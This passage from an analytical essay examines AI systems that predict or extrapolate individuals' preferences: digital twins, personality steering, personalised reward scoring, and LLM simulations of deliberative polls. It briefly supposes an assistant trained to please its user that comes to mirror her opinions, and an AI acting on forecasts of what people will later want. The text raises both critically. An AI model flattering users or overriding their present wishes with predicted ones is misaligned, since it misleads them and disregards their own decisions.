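In one *Twin-2K-500* task, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, and about the same share refused when asked again. Only 4% of their digital twins refused. The twins therefore accepted the vaccine on behalf of at least nine in ten of the people who didn't want it, even if every twin that refused belonged to someone who had also refused. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins' answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have. These twins ran on a small model from 2025 and had no medical conversations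 to draw on, so a purpose-built predictor might do much better. Still, it would need to protect the people whose refusals a model tends to miss.

Critics of preference predictors also object that even an accurate forecast of a patient's refusal lacks the authority of a refusal she makes herself. The natural reply is that an unconscious patient can't refuse, and the alternative is usually a relative's guess, which isn't her decision either and may reflect what the relative can bear.

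A related objection is that a predictor could be right about a person and still be treating her as a member of a group. For example, it might infer that a woman would decline dialysis from the fact that women of her age and religion often do. The nearly equal results for full twins and demographic twins show that this is a real risk, and a correct answer alone wouldn't reveal it. Relatives can at least explain why they think she would decline. Both objections would be much weaker if a patient had tried the predictor while she was well, read the reasons it gave and asked her doctors to use it.

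### Assistants with a matching personality

Personality alignment is less demanding, since the model doesn't have to predict any decision. The main early work is *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024). It used data from 307,313 volunteers who had rated how accurately statements described them, in one questionnaire with 120 items and another with 300. The task was to use a person's answers to the shorter questionnaire to make a language model answer the longer one as that person had.

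Their method changes a model's internal activity and leaves its parameters alone. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that combine information from different parts of a text. Zhu and colleagues feed the model statements from a person's questionnaire with answers of yes or no, and train a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell the two kinds of example apart. They select the heads where this works best. While the model writes, they add a push to the output $h$ of each selected head:

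$$h' = h+\alpha\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ points in the direction the classifier found, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They search for the $\alpha$ between 0 and 10 that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

With a small Llama model, the adjusted answers differed from the person's by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.2 points when the model only had examples of the person's answers in its prompt. The longer questionnaire contains the shorter one, so if the test used all of it, the method had already used two-fifths of the questions.

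Whether users benefit is less clear. In a small test on everyday requests, people preferred an assistant with their own personality 38% of the time and the unmodified model about 31% of the time, and the rest were ties. An assistant that matches a person's personality may also share that person's faults. Zhu and colleagues found that making a model more conscientious raised its score on a set of maths problems from 73.5 to 74.2, while making it less conscientious lowered the score to 72.8. Those differences are tiny, but few careless people would want their assistant to be even slightly more careless.

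Later methods often aim at preferences instead of traits. In the scheme that Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe, an assistant remembers what it learns about a user, draws on this when it responds, and updates it from feedback, within limits set by general values such as honesty. In the simplest version, a user $u$ has a stance $p_i$ between −1 and 1 on each quality a response might have. If a response has ratings $r_i$ on those qualities, its value to her is

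$$R^u=\sum_i p_i\,r_i$$

Suppose Mara's stance is 0.8 on brevity and −0.5 on pushiness. A short message accepting her refusal, rated 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for pushiness, is worth 0.67 to her (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1). A longer one urging her to try the job, rated 0.5 and 0.9, is worth −0.05. An assistant that maximised this sum would always choose the first message, even if she later wished it had encouraged her. Guan and colleagues note that most methods treat such stances as constant across contexts, and they list changes in preference over time among the technical challenges.

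People may not want an assistant whose personality resembles theirs. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic such as space exploration with an AI assistant for a few minutes. They randomly made the assistant extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against the topic. People trusted assistants that shared their opinion more (a standardised coefficient of 0.22) and found them warmer and more competent. The trust coefficient for a shared personality was −0.07. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extraverts did, perhaps because neither side kept the conversation going.

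The study varied only extraversion, and a few minutes of talking about space exploration reveal little about what someone would want from an assistant over several years. But the results suggest that if a company trained assistants to please their users, Mara's assistant would come to share her opinions, largely regardless of her personality. It would also become less useful for finding out what she would think on reflection. Participants rated the assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking with one that disagreed.

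### Predicting a change of mind

*Deliberative polls* come closest to extrapolation with real people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) says they aim to reveal what a representative group of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issue and answer the survey again. By then they know more and have thought about the issue for longer and with other people, which is a very modest version of what Yudkowsky's AI would model.

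*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether language models predict such changes, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters deliberated about national policy. Among other things, participants rated mostly hostile statements about supporters of the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 10. Their hostility fell by an average of 0.21. Wali and Tayyab gave five models the participants' demographic details, then compared the models' answers with and without the briefings.

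| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

All five models predicted the real change less accurately than a forecast of no change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 among GPT-5.1's simulated voters and among Gemini's, which was more than it had fallen among real voters after deliberation.

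The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the real voters also met and talked, and a few demographic facts say little about how anyone responds to an argument. Stronger models also exist now. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these objections by using newer models and building simulated people from the survey records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. The simulated group's opinions differed from the real panel's at the start and changed differently afterwards.

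Other experiments by Jang and colleagues help to explain why. They simulated Korean citizens discussing policy in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. In five of the six models, groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier remarks, so persuasion by the others may not explain the shift. Far fewer changed sides when given a one-line reminder of their starting position.

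The effect of the reminder is worrying when an AI extrapolates Mara's preferences, because the result would depend mainly on how an engineer had worded the prompt. The modelled Mara may stay timid through ten simulated years on stage if the prompt keeps repeating that she is timid, but become bold by the second conference if it mentions this only once. Either result could come with a convincing account of how she got there.

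Some simulated changes of mind are just inconsistency. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measures how often real and simulated people answer the same question twice and land on opposite sides of the issue. Real people switched sides in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while simulated people did so in about 15% to 18% of cases with most methods. The paper's proposed method lowered the rate to 7.4% on one model, so better design can probably fix this inconsistency, but making a simulated person change her mind for the right reasons is harder.

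These studies compare averages or percentages for groups. A model could correctly predict that average hostility will fall by 0.21 and still be wrong about every voter. It is hard to find published studies that forecast how a particular person's views would change and then check the forecast against that person.

### Why extrapolated wishes have no answer key

Researchers can check a simulation against the person's own answers, but they can't check an extrapolation of Mara's preferences this way because the Mara who knows every relevant fact doesn't exist.

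Waiting until Mara has learned more solves only part of the problem. If she spends ten years on stage and comes to love it, that confirms a forecast about those years, but no one can then learn what she would have wanted after ten more years of translating at home instead. And if the AI had told her that she would love the stage, its forecast may have helped make that true.

Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that the AI should act on the wishes it predicts. An AI might correctly predict that a lonely man will join a cult next spring and be grateful for it by autumn, but his gratitude would be no better evidence than the new Chloe's.

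Simulating Ines accurately can't establish what she would want once she knew what parties were like, because two simulations could predict every refusal equally well and still disagree completely about that.

### Three partial tests

Several parts of the problem can still be tested. Long-running panels, which survey the same people for years, could show whether an AI can predict how particular people develop. Researchers would build a model of each person from an early survey, seal its forecasts, and compare them with her later answers. Let $x_i$ be a person's first answer, $y_i$ her later one and $\hat y_i$ the forecast. A simple score is

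$$S=1-\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i|x_i-y_i|}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that assumes nobody will change scores 0. If three people first answer 6, 3 and 5 and later answer 8, 3 and 4, they change by 3 points in total. Forecasts of 7, 4 and 4 are wrong by 2 points in total, so they score 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The AI should also be compared with a forecast that everyone changes as people of their age usually do, because it could beat the no-change forecast by knowing about ageing and nothing about the individual.

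Testing on old panels gives quick results, but models trained on recent text already contain a great deal about what happened after the early surveys. Knowledge of an election is hard to remove from a model, just as the twins' knowledge of how many African countries there are was. The safest test uses new panels and takes years. It would measure how well an AI predicts ordinary development, including what people pick up from illness, fashion and bad company, some of which an idealised self isn't supposed to keep.

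Deliberation experiments are quicker and come closer to testing what people would prefer if they were better informed. Before the event, an AI would forecast how each participant's answers will change. Organisers would randomly assign some people to a control group that answers the same surveys before and after the event but doesn't deliberate, because some people change their answers anyway. If 20% of deliberators and 8% of the control group switched sides, deliberation would account for about 12 percentage points, but the comparison wouldn't show which people switched because of it. Asking each person several times before and after the event would help identify them. Some events have no control group, including one of the three online deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization* (2026).

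The same experiments could test claims about character. Participants could fill in trait and value questionnaires at both surveys, and friends who didn't know each participant's group could describe them. This would show whether a person's character stays the same when they become better informed, at least over a few days. Organisers could also present the arguments in random order. If people who heard them in different orders ended up with different views, an AI that reported a single extrapolated wish for each person would be overconfident.

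Friends and relatives could also judge the AI's models. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the interview study measured how well the simulations' answers matched participants' recorded answers, but didn't ask anyone close to the participants whether a simulation seemed like them. Mara's sister could talk with models extrapolated from several women and try to pick out Mara's. Her success would measure only the likeness that a sister notices.

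The remaining approach is to ask people whether they accept the AI's extrapolation of their preferences. The AI would tell Mara what it thinks she would want after reflection and why, and she would say whether she agrees. This applies the acceptance test directly, but the rate of agreement might be high because the AI explains things persuasively, because the result is flattering, or because most people want much the same thing.

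A decoy would help test whether people accept an extrapolation because it fits them individually. Each participant could read two equally polished extrapolations, her own and one the AI had made for a stranger of similar age and background, without knowing which was which. If 70% accepted their own and 65% accepted the stranger's, very little of the agreement would depend on the individual. If only 20% accepted the stranger's, the AI would have found something specific to each person that she recognises on reflection. Researchers should ask everyone again a month later, including those who refused, when the explanation has had time to fade from memory. Someone who first rejects an extrapolation and later accepts it without further persuasion gives better evidence that it fits than someone who agrees immediately.
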